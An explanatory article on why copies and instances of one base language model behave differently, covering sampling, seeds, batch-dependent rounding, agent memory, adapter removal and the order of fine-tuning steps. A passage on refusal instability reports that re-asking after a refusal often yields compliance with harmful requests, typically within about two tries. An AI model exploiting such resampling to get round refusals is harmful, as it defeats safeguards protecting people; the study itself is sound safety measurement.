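# How fine-tuned copies of one base model drift apart, and what distance measures reveal

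## What can differ between copies of one base model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Training a large one from scratch is expensive, so developers usually do it once and then make many models from the result, perhaps one that holds conversations and another that writes database queries. These models start from identical numbers but end up behaving differently, sometimes slightly and sometimes a lot. Even a single model can respond differently to two users without any retraining, because its output depends on more than the model itself.

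### Weights, activations and probabilities

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them, arranged in matrices across its layers. Before text reaches the first layer, a tokenizer splits it into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Each layer then combines its input with its weights and passes on a new list of numbers for every token. These intermediate results, called activations or hidden representations, change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same.

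The model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary from the activations at the last position. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, works through a toy case in which a customer-support system receives the words "refund order please" and has four candidate next tokens. At a temperature of 1, their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking for clarification and 0.019 for denying the request.

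A separate piece of software, the decoder, picks the token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable one, and a sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. The decoder appends the token to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

### How one base becomes many copies

Pretraining produces the base model by running a network over a very large body of general text and adjusting its weights, step by step, to give more probability to the token that comes next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the pretrained weights and ΔΦ is the update. A copy is the base model plus an update, and two copies fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained checkpoint form a same-base pair.

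In full fine-tuning, the update has as many numbers as the base model. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), whose update has far fewer. LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r can be as low as one or two. A is initially random and B is all zeros, so BA is zero and the copy is identical to its base when training starts.

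For GPT-3, this reduced the storage needed per copy from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models that share one set of pretrained weights take up roughly 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes if each is stored in full. Switching from one copy to another means subtracting one low-rank product from the weights and adding another. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) still lists this ease of switching among the technique's main advantages.

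### Five things that fix an output

A copy on a disk does nothing. What a user meets is an instance: one running execution of the model, with its own context, memory and random draws. Its output depends on five things:

output = F(W₀, Δ, s, r, e)

W₀ now stands for all the base weights and Δ for the whole update. The adapted state, s, is everything the instance has accumulated on top of its weights, including the conversation up to and including the latest prompt, stored memories and cached computations. r stands for the random draws and e for the numerical execution, meaning the precision and order of the hardware's arithmetic. F covers whatever a comparison holds constant, such as the network's architecture, the tokenizer and the decoding settings.

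An adapter belongs to Δ if a developer trained it and shipped it as part of a copy, and to s if an instance acquires it during use.

A decoder's "random" numbers normally come from a deterministic algorithm, and a single starting number, the seed, fixes the entire sequence. Numerical execution matters because computers round, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in their last digits. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is handling. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen, and all the later text then builds on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of a single input, with no sampling, produced 80 different outputs.

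Two replicas produce the same output if they have the same weights, context, decoder and random stream and run under the same numerical conditions. Hydari and Iqbal show this by induction. The replicas compute the same probabilities, draw the same random number and therefore pick the same token. Their contexts are then still equal, so the same argument applies to the next token. Real hardware comes close to this. When Karvonen and colleagues had one party generate text and another recompute it from a shared seed, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly.

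The five terms also separate two comparisons that are easy to run together.

| | Two instances of one copy | Two copies of one base |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights (W₀) | same | same |
| Update (Δ) | same | different |
| Adapted state (s) | may differ | may differ |
| Random draws (r) | may differ | may differ |
| Numerical execution (e) | may differ | may differ |

Anything that can make two instances of one copy differ can also make instances of two different copies differ. So if two fine-tuned models answer a question differently, the fine-tuning may not be the cause. An investigator has to match the last three terms, or average over them, before attributing the difference to Δ.

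### A different draw or a different distribution

Suppose a customer sends the support system from the toy example the same message on Monday and on Tuesday. The system looks up the order on Monday and escalates the case on Tuesday. Both actions were drawn independently from the same distribution, and with the four probabilities given above, two such draws disagree about 53% of the time. The customer may well conclude, wrongly, that someone has changed the system.

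Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 with the same scores changes the probabilities to 0.453, 0.255, 0.214 and 0.079. In a hundred runs, escalations go from about 20 to about 25 or 26, and refusals from about 2 to about 8. The distribution has changed, although any single run would look ordinary under either setting. For comparing copies, a model's disposition is this set of probabilities over what it might do, so of the two cases, only this one changes the disposition.

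*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned the distinction into a statistical test. The test compares P, the reference model's distribution over prompts and completions, with Q, the same distribution for the model in question. The tester collects completions from both models and checks whether the data are compatible with P = Q. If completions resemble each other more within each set than across the two sets, the sets probably came from different distributions. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the best version of the test had a median power of 77.4%, where power is the chance of detecting a real difference. The differences tested were changes a provider might make without announcing them, such as quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money.

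The same test also showed that fine-tuning on one kind of text can shift a model's distribution on an unrelated kind. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, on computer code and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the training data, which took 42 small steps, the test already detected the change more than half the time.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, provides an everyday example of a changed distribution. In the spring of 2026, users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a new line in the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) that capped the length of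 its replies. The new line lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from "normal variation" in user feedback.

None of the three changes altered the weights, and the company reports that its API, through which developers call the same models directly, was unaffected. Whether the model's disposition changed depends on what is held fixed. The probabilities of its outputs changed given only what the user typed, but not given the complete context, including instructions and settings. Anyone who claims that a disposition has changed therefore has to specify whether they mean the copy's disposition, which W₀ and Δ determine, or an instance's, which also depends on its state and settings.

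Numerical execution can contribute to either kind of difference, in the random draw or in the distribution. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities it returned. The values fluctuated around a stable average. Such fluctuations behave like one more random draw and average out over many requests. If the average itself moves, for example because the provider has switched hardware, the distribution has changed. The two kinds of difference can also become harder to separate over time, because a token drawn by chance stays in the context, and perhaps in memory, and affects whatever comes after it.

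### Four places to take a distance

Two copies can differ in their weights, both in how far apart they are and in which directions they moved from the base. They can differ in their representations, so that the same inputs produce activations with a different arrangement. Their solutions can differ in structure, either because they lie in disconnected regions of good weights or because they use different internal features to do the task. They can also differ in behaviour, meaning which outputs they produce and how often.

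Comparisons of weights, representations and outputs may disagree, so the one that is easiest to compute may not be able to stand in for the rest. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, points out that different representations can produce similar outputs, and that representations which look similar can still lead to different outputs. Differences in weights can also mislead. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found that adapters trained from different seeds computed nearly the same function, even though their updates pointed in almost unrelated directions.

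### What the measurements are for

The most basic use of distance measures is to support reproducibility. A researcher who tests a model through a third-party API assumes that it serves the advertised model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution from the weights Meta had released. Some differed more than an entirely different model would have. Those services may have changed in the two years since, but an experiment run through one of the 11 at the time did not test the published model.

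Another use is judging whether a test result applies beyond the copy tested. Safety evaluators and regulators examine one copy at one moment, and people then rely on the result for other copies and later dates. This can be reasonable when the copies are close. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that per-prompt refusal rates correlated at 0.984 between two copies of one base, against 0.811 when the second copy came from a new pretraining run on the same data. But their two copies were fine-tuned on the same examples in a different order, so the result is weak evidence about copies that developers tuned for different jobs.

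The high correlation within a base also means that a model's behaviour can reveal its origin. Someone who suspects that a product is a disguised copy of a known model can look for the resemblance. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) separates this task, fingerprinting, from change detection, which means checking only whether the model behind an address has changed. Fingerprinting needs a measure that is robust to small modifications, whereas change detection needs one that reacts to them.

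Change detection matters because an endpoint's behaviour can change while its speed and uptime stay normal. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists what can change behind such an endpoint, including the weights, tokenizer, caching, routing and hardware. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. In the laboratory, their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

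That sensitivity is useful only if the investigator knows what values the measure gives when nothing of interest has changed. Chauvin and colleagues compared each model with itself a thousand times before comparing it with a modified version. The spread of those results is the noise floor, and a distance between two copies is meaningful only if it exceeds that floor.

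## How do instances with the same frozen weights come to behave differently?

Two instances of one copy run on the same weights, so any difference between them must come from the random draws, the numerical execution or the adapted state. The draws are the easiest to follow because they enter the calculation at a single point.

### Drawing one token

Suppose the softmax has turned the scores into probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three candidate tokens, A, B and C. A pseudo-random number generator then produces a number between 0 and 1. A simple decoder selects A if the number is below 0.7, B if it is at least 0.7 but below 0.9, and C otherwise. The chosen token joins the context, and the next draw uses the next number in the generator's sequence.

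Temperature shifts the boundaries between tokens before the draw, without changing the numbers the generator produces. Halving it in this example widens A's share from 0.7 to about 0.91, so a draw of 0.8, which used to select B, now selects A.

If the next token has three candidates with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two instances that draw independently pick the same one with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. If the probabilities stayed the same at every step, the instances would agree ten times in a row only about 0.2% of the time (0.54¹⁰). Much ordinary text is more predictable. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, two instances agree on ten tokens in a row about two-thirds of the time, but on a hundred only about 2% of the time. Long replies will therefore almost always differ somewhere, even if each choice is close to certain.

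Hydari and Iqbal argue by induction that synchronised seeds remove the differences caused by random sampling, as long as both generators have produced the same number of random numbers so far. The numerical environment must also match, because a rounding difference can change which token is sampled. For example, if draws below 0.70000 select token A and draws just above it select token B, a draw of 0.70001 selects B. If rounding moves the boundary to 0.70002, the same draw selects A.

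A seed can also make instances more alike than intended. Liu and Han (2026) explain in *Break Step* how this happens in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. For every token in the vocabulary, vLLM draws a random number q from an exponential distribution, then emits the token with the highest ratio of probability to q. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their draws are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. The ratios are 0.78, 1.0 and 0.2, so vLLM emits B even though A is more than three times as likely. Over many draws, vLLM emits each token in proportion to its probability.

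If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch of prompts, each request gets its own generator, but all the generators start in the same state. A token that gets a very small q at the fifth step then has an advantage at the fifth step of every reply, whatever the prompt. In five base models, Liu and Han found that 6% to 9% of the texts generated under one shared seed opened with the same three words as another text in the batch, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed. Each text alone is a correct sample from the model, so nobody could spot the problem from one reply. But anyone who treats such a batch as hundreds of independent samples overstates the sample size.

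### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

Two instances with the same context often produce different text even at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy and involves no random sampling. This happens because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added, and that order can differ between instances.

When each step of a sum is rounded, the order of addition can change the result. With three digits of precision, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and so does adding a second 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different results, though their exact total is zero.

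Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order of a sum changes between runs of a language model because parallel cores finish at different times. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip gives results that match to the last bit, and the calculations that produce a token normally contain no step in which the finishing order matters.

The batch size changes with traffic, because a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together. Batch size can affect how the server's kernels (the small programs that run on the chip) divide up the long sums in normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. With a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores and combine the partial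 sums at the end, which adds the same numbers in a different order. The server would return the same results if it received exactly the same traffic again, but a user controls only one of the requests.

Karvonen and colleagues cite a count of 80 different outputs in 1,000 greedy runs, which comes from Thinking Machines Lab's test of this idea in September 2025. The lab had Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, answer one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 80 texts were identical for their first 102 tokens and then began to differ. The lab then swapped in batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Since nothing else needed to change, batch size is a convincing explanation for the variation in this test. The count of 80 is little guide to how much outputs would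 vary with other prompts or models.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism. It describes how the team added batch-invariant kernels to SGLang, another program for running models. Such kernels run somewhat slower because they cannot always divide the work in the fastest way for the current load.

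A later measurement suggests that the size of the effect differs widely between models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) collected five temperature-zero replies to each of 876 prompts, using vLLM without special settings for determinism. Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical replies for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. Larsen considers rounding in batched inference the likely cause, but did not test this by repeating the runs with determinism switched on.

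### How often sampling changes a refusal

Two replies with different wording may still give the same answer. Larsen's main experiment examined a more important difference, whether the model agrees to a harmful request. It used 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of such requests. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each prompt under 20 settings (four temperatures with five seeds each). Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then classified each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

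The label changed at least once for 18% of the prompts in the steadiest model, Gemma 3 12B, and for 28% in the least steady, Qwen 3 8B. These figures combine the effect of random draws with the effect of temperature, which changes the distribution itself. Comparing five seeds at one temperature gives a better measure of the draws alone. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed among those five replies.

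| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The label can change from one reply to the next even when the model's disposition stays the same. If a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time, five independent replies will include both refusals and non-refusals about 41% of the time. The percentages would also rise with ten seeds instead of five.

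Some of the changes are errors by the judge, which ran at a temperature of 1. Among prompts whose five greedy replies were byte-identical, Larsen found that the judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 in Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 in Llama. So at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changed labels at temperature zero had nothing to do with the model. The real number is probably higher, because this check can only detect judge errors when the replies are identical. Counting partial compliance, the middle category, as refusal lowers the average rate over all 20 settings from 24.9% to 11.4%.

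The remaining variation is concentrated in certain kinds of request. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted material had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough. The model's probability of refusing seems to be close to one for some requests and somewhere in the middle for others, and chance has much effect only on the latter.

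Because replies to the same prompt can vary, a single reply can misrepresent a model's usual behavior in testing. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of all five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. The variation also helps an attacker, who can ask again after a refusal. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant reply, the median expected number of attempts until the first success was two. Larsen tested only small models and plain requests, so the rates may be quite different for the largest models or for prompts designed to get around a refusal.

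### From one token to a different history

In a chat, an unlucky token affects one reply and perhaps the ones that follow. In an agent, software turns the text into actions, in a process Hydari and Iqbal describe as a loop. The agent starts each round in a state that includes its goal, the conversation, its memory, its tools and the condition of the outside world. The model produces text, the software parses it into an action, the environment returns an observation, and all of this goes into the state for the next round.

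Two instances of the refund system might receive the same message from a customer, but one calls the order-lookup tool and the other calls the escalation tool. The first gets back an order record, which might show that the parcel arrived damaged, and the second gets back a ticket number. Each result is added to that instance's context, so when the customer writes again to ask for news, the two instances respond from different information.

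From here on, synchronising the seeds no longer ensures that the two instances behave alike. They now assign different probabilities to their next tokens, so even the same draw can lead to different choices. The difference in r, the random draws, has produced a difference in s, the adapted state. The runs may still converge, for instance if the second instance looks up the order on its next turn, but nothing in the loop guarantees this, especially after an action that is hard to undo, such as issuing a refund.

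Two instances that have generated the same tokens throughout can also diverge when their tools return different results. A database row may change between the two lookups, or one request may time out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed doesn't control these events. To replay an agent's run, an investigator also has to record what each tool returned and feed the same results back in.

### What an instance accumulates

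Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, call language models "stateless at inference". A model retains nothing between calls, so an agent can use only the parts of its past that the surrounding software supplies again. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, makes the same point about groups of agents that run on one small frozen model. The agents share every weight, so any lasting specialisation must arise in their individual memories.

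Adapted state comes in several forms, which differ in how long they last and in what it takes to remove them.

| Adapted state | What persists | What a reset restores |
|---|---|---|
| Context and cache | The session's text, for as long as the software sends it | The distribution of a new session |
| Stored memory | Notes or records that carry over to later sessions | The same, once the store is empty or back at a saved version |
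| Soft prompt | Trained vectors, usually in a file | The copy without the soft prompt |
| Swappable adapter | Small trained matrices, usually in a file | The underlying copy, if its weights are intact |
| Weights updated during use | Changed weights, or an adapter that keeps changing | The earlier weights, if someone can remove the update or has saved them |

The context is the text the model receives, and the cache holds calculations the model has already done on that text. If only the cache is deleted, the model can recompute it from the context, which takes time but changes the output by no more than rounding. Deleting the context removes the history itself. To test whether the history is still there, Perrier and Bennett propose giving an agent the identification number 2934 in the first turn and asking for it in the fourth.

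Stored memory works by putting text back into the context. An agent saves notes at the end of a session, and the software retrieves the relevant ones later. Two instances that saved different notes will differ for as long as the notes exist, even if both start a fresh conversation. Agents can also store things other than text. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026) gives each agent a table of probabilities for moving between moods such as "calm" and "impulsive", and has the agent edit the table after reflecting on what it did. In a simulation, agents that started with identical tables developed distinct, stable ones. The simulation contained no language model, so it is mainly evidence that the editing rule can amplify small differences.

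A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors that the software places before the word vectors of the user's text. An adapter changes the calculation inside the layers. Neither alters the base weights, so an operator can restore the original model by removing whichever was used. But if the operator has added the adapter's matrices into the base weights, as Hu and colleagues do for speed, subtracting them can leave differences in the last digits of the weights. Reloading the original file leaves none.

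Updating weights during use is the least familiar case. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) mentions one such system, TMEM, which makes low-rank updates during an agent's task. If the updates stay in a separate adapter, unloading it resets the instance. If the system writes them into the base weights, those weights are no longer frozen, and the instance has in effect become a new copy.

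### Removing an adapter

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, tested whether removal really brings the old behaviour back. The experiments used two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In one arm, Konduru trained an adapter on top of frozen weights and then unloaded it. In the other, he changed the weights directly. He compared the probabilities before and after with KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical, and defined a recoverability factor:

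RF = 1 − KL(original, after the reset) / KL(original, adapted)

An RF of 1 means the reset undid the whole change, and 0 means it undid none of it. Unloading the adapter brought the divergence below one millionth and gave an RF of 1. Direct changes to the weights gave an RF of 0 throughout. After the reset, the smallest change tested left a divergence of 0.169 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.355 in the 3-billion-parameter model, and the largest left about 15 in both.

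Most of this contrast follows from the design. Konduru kept no copy of the original weights in the second arm, so there was nothing to restore, and the divergence "after the reset" was just the divergence that the change had caused. Restoring a saved copy would have scored 1 there as well. The adapter arm succeeds because the frozen base weights serve as a backup. The result is a useful check that unloading works as it should on two small models from one family. However, the changes in the second arm were irreversible because the original weights had not been saved, so the result is weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that changes to shared weights are irreversible by nature.

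### Twins with different histories

Removing an adapter shows what happens when an agent loses state. Cochinescu studied the opposite process, in which two identical agents accumulate different state and may diverge. He first defines a measure that separates the effect of state from random sampling. Let T be the transcript so far, H the agent's hidden state and Y its next response. The conditional mutual information I(Y; H | T) measures how much H helps to predict Y once T is known. An agent that merely samples at a high temperature scores zero, however varied its replies are. A positive score doesn't prove that history matters, because a fixed hidden personality would produce one too, so the experiment needs two agents that start out identical.

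The agents ran on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose weights never changed. Software around the model stored twelve numbers, six for style and six for topics. On each turn, it selected at most three items from a pool of twelve simulated "experiences" and the current prompt, then shifted the numbers towards them. It was more likely to select items that fitted the current state, so an early leaning could reinforce itself. The software then turned the numbers into written instructions, had the model generate four replies, and kept the one that best combined novelty with fit.

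Twins began with the same twelve numbers. In one condition, they went through 24 turns with different experiences and prompts. In the other, the experiences and prompts were the same, and the twins differed only by a small amount of random noise in the state. At fixed checkpoints, Cochinescu asked each twin three questions, collected twelve replies to each, and compared average style, such as sentence length and the use of common function words. A single reply per twin would have been useless for this because, once the states differ at all, the twins draw random numbers at different points and their seeds no longer match. The two replies can then look unrelated even if the states are almost the same.

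Before generating any text, Cochinescu simulated the twelve numbers on their own and predicted that the distance between twins would rise and then level off. Over 40 turns, twins with different histories were predicted to be 3.25 times as far apart as twins with the same history. An artificial text generator, built to respond strongly to the state, roughly reproduced the curve. Over ten pairs the ratio was 1.87, but its 95% interval ran from 0.85 to 5.07, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

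Results from the real model did not confirm the prediction. In the final run, with 16 pairs analyzed, twins with different histories ended only 0.003 further apart than twins with the same history, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.019. The average curve leveled off as predicted, but its shape means little because the distance was no larger than noise.

One comparison did find that the stored state influenced the agent's text. When the software reset the state's twelve numbers on every turn, the agent's style became less consistent, by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1 (interval 0.018 to 0.039). Cochinescu notes that a fixed setting could have had the same influence without any accumulated history, and he introduced this comparison only after an earlier criterion had failed.

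I would not read the null result as evidence that experience leaves agents unchanged.

The run was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.04 but not one of a few thousandths. More importantly, the model received only the current prompt and the instructions derived from the twelve numbers, not the earlier conversation, which is the main way history affects a real agent. An even smaller model, with half a billion parameters, did not follow the style instructions reliably, so the twins' states could differ with little effect on their text. This is a small study of one model by one author, and it shows that different states do not necessarily produce measurably different behaviour.

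### Does the difference last?

If the software clears all of an instance's adapted state, the instance has the same weights and inputs as a new one, and therefore the same distribution over replies. Individual replies will still differ because random sampling and numerical rounding still vary. Divergence through context and memory is therefore reversible, although it can last for months if nobody clears the memory.

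In practice, it is hard to find all of the state. Suppose an agent writes notes while an adapter is active, and the operator later unloads the adapter. The agent is running on the base model again, but its notes are still in the memory store and will go into future contexts. The agent may also have edited files or opened tickets, which it will come across when it next uses its tools.

Telling an agent to return to its old behaviour adds to its context rather than resetting the agent. Perrier and Bennett measure how well this works by the share of the drift that a series of corrective prompts reverses. An agent can score well on this measure and still have the whole episode in its context, where it may affect later replies.

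A reset also fails once someone has trained on the outputs. In the second half of their study, Liu and Han show how a random draw can end up in the weights this way. They had a base model continue 4,200 prompts, kept 2,100 of the texts, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base on them, and used that copy to write the next generation of texts. The fraction of four-word sequences in the texts that were unique started at 0.98 or higher, and its value after three generations depended on how they had set the seeds.

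| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all requests, the same in every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One seed for all requests, new in every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| A seed per request, the same in every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| A seed per request, new in every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Diversity collapsed only when requests shared the same random draws and those draws were repeated in each generation. The shared draws put certain phrases into many texts, and fine-tuning made those phrases more probable, so the same draws produced them even more often in the next generation. Rerunning a chain with the same seed changed the result by at most 0.017, far less than the gap between conditions. Seven models from five families, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, lost diversity in this way. The collapse did not occur at a temperature of 0.7.

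Liu and Han then gave every request its own seed, using the third-generation weights of StableLM-2-1.6B. Most of the diversity returned, but 46% of the new texts still opened with the phrase that had filled every text under the shared seed. The phrase was by then part of the copy's update, so clearing the context or changing the seed could not remove it.

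## Why does fine-tuning twice from one start give two different models?

Fine-tuning a base model twice with the same examples and settings usually produces two different sets of weights. Training is a calculation, and repeating a calculation exactly gives the same result, so something must have differed between the runs. Often it is something the developer never chose, such as the order of the examples.

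### What varies between two runs

Fine-tuning proceeds in steps. At each step, the software takes a small group of examples, called a minibatch, and computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Two runs can differ in four respects:

- **Order of examples.** The software normally shuffles the data before each pass, which also changes which examples share a minibatch.
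- **Initial values of new parameters.** The pretrained weights are the same in both runs, but fine-tuning often adds some of its own. In LoRA, the first gradient for the matrix B depends on the random starting values of A, so two copies move apart at the first step.
- **Dropout.** Some recipes switch off a random subset of activations at every step, so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them.
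- **Numerical nondeterminism.** Rounding differences arise in training as they do in text generation.

A seed fixes the first three but not the last. Many programs derive all their random choices from one seed, so changing it does not show which choice made the difference. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Jesse Dodge and colleagues separated the first two by using one seed for the order of examples and another for the initial values when fine-tuning BERT, a language model from Google. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, cites the study as evidence that data order contributes substantially to the variation between fine-tuning runs.

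Data order alone can also produce two different models. Chang and colleagues compared fine-tuned copies in which the seed controlled only the order of the examples, because their recipe had no dropout and added no new weights.

### Why the order of two steps matters

The order of the examples affects the final weights even if both runs see every example once. The software computes each gradient at the weights left by the previous step, so changing the order changes the gradients. If it computed every gradient at the starting weights, order would not matter, because a sum of gradients is the same in any order.

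Let A and B be two minibatches, or two whole tasks, with gradients g_A and g_B at the starting weights θ₀. Their Hessians, H_A and H_B, are matrices of second derivatives that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. The step size, or learning rate, is η.

A step on A moves the weights to θ₀ − ηg_A. At this new point, the gradient of B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. Taking the step on B from there gives

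θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

and the opposite order gives

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η are identical, so they cancel when one line is subtracted from the other:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The terms left out are of size η³. Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields.

A model with a single weight, x, illustrates the effect. Let the loss on A be (x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = 1, and the loss on B be 3(x + 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = −1. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1.

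| | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the first step | −1 | 3 |
| Weight after the first step | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gradient at the second step | 3.3 | −1.3 |
| Final weight | −0.23 | −0.17 |

The second derivatives are 1 for A and 3 for B, so the formula gives 0.1² × (3 × (−1) − 1 × 3) = −0.06. This is exactly the difference between −0.23 and −0.17, because quadratic losses have no higher-order terms.

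For any two losses of this kind, with curvatures h_A and h_B and lowest points m_A and m_B, the formula simplifies to η²h_A h_B(m_B − m_A). The order matters only if the lowest points differ, and it matters more if the losses are steeply curved. Training on a task last, rather than first, leaves the weight closer to that task's lowest point. A real network has many weights and less regular losses, so this result is only a guide.

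Halving the step to 0.05 cuts the difference to a quarter, from 0.06 to 0.015, so the effect of one swap can be tiny. But a new shuffle reorders the whole training run, and once the two runs' weights differ, they compute every later gradient at different weights.

### Testing the formula on language models

In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (July 2026), Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko examined nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. They first trained a LoRA adapter in each model on a mixture of five tasks. From that point, they took one training step on one task and then one on another, in both orders. The three tasks they paired were judging whether a film review is positive, answering yes-or-no questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

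They expressed the order effect as a fraction c, the distance between the two endpoints divided by the distance that one of the runs had travelled. The formula predicts that

c ≈ ηκ, where κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖

In the one-weight example, κ is 6/2 = 3. For a step of 0.1, the predicted value is 0.30 and the actual value is 0.06/0.23 = 0.26. For a step of 0.05, the predicted value is 0.15 and the actual value is 0.14, so the approximation improves as the steps get smaller.

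A language model's full Hessian is far too large to store, but software can compute its product with a vector without building the matrix. Two such products give κ. Two of the nine models failed a numerical check on these products, so the comparison uses the other seven. The median ratio of the measured order effect to the predicted one was 1.002, and 94% of 218 measurements in the middle of the range were within 10% of the prediction.

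The agreement is a good check of the derivation and the code, but it doesn't test prediction, because both sides of the comparison used the same minibatches and sampling noise could not make them disagree. An earlier version used different gradient estimates on the two sides, and its results for individual models scattered by a factor of about ten. A follow-up traced nearly all of that scatter to minibatch noise.

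Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also found that the step size at which the order effect reached 10% ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.05. Even within one model, κ differed by a factor of up to 15 between task pairs. So there is no common learning rate below which a developer can ignore the order.

A single update was much easier to predict than a pair. In a typical run of each model, the loss changed almost in proportion to the size of the step for weight shifts of up to 0.01, the largest in the main test. In 15 of 41 cases, the order effect reached 10% at a shift smaller than 0.01. So a developer might know quite accurately what each of two updates does alone and still be wrong about their combined effect.

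In full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, order mattered sooner. On the three models small enough to test, κ was typically four times as large as with LoRA, and in one case 60 times. The formula still predicted the 10% point roughly correctly, but elsewhere the measured effect was 1.56 times the predicted one, so the formula failed a test that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko had set in advance. They suspect rounding error, which is consistent with the mismatch being largest at the smallest steps.

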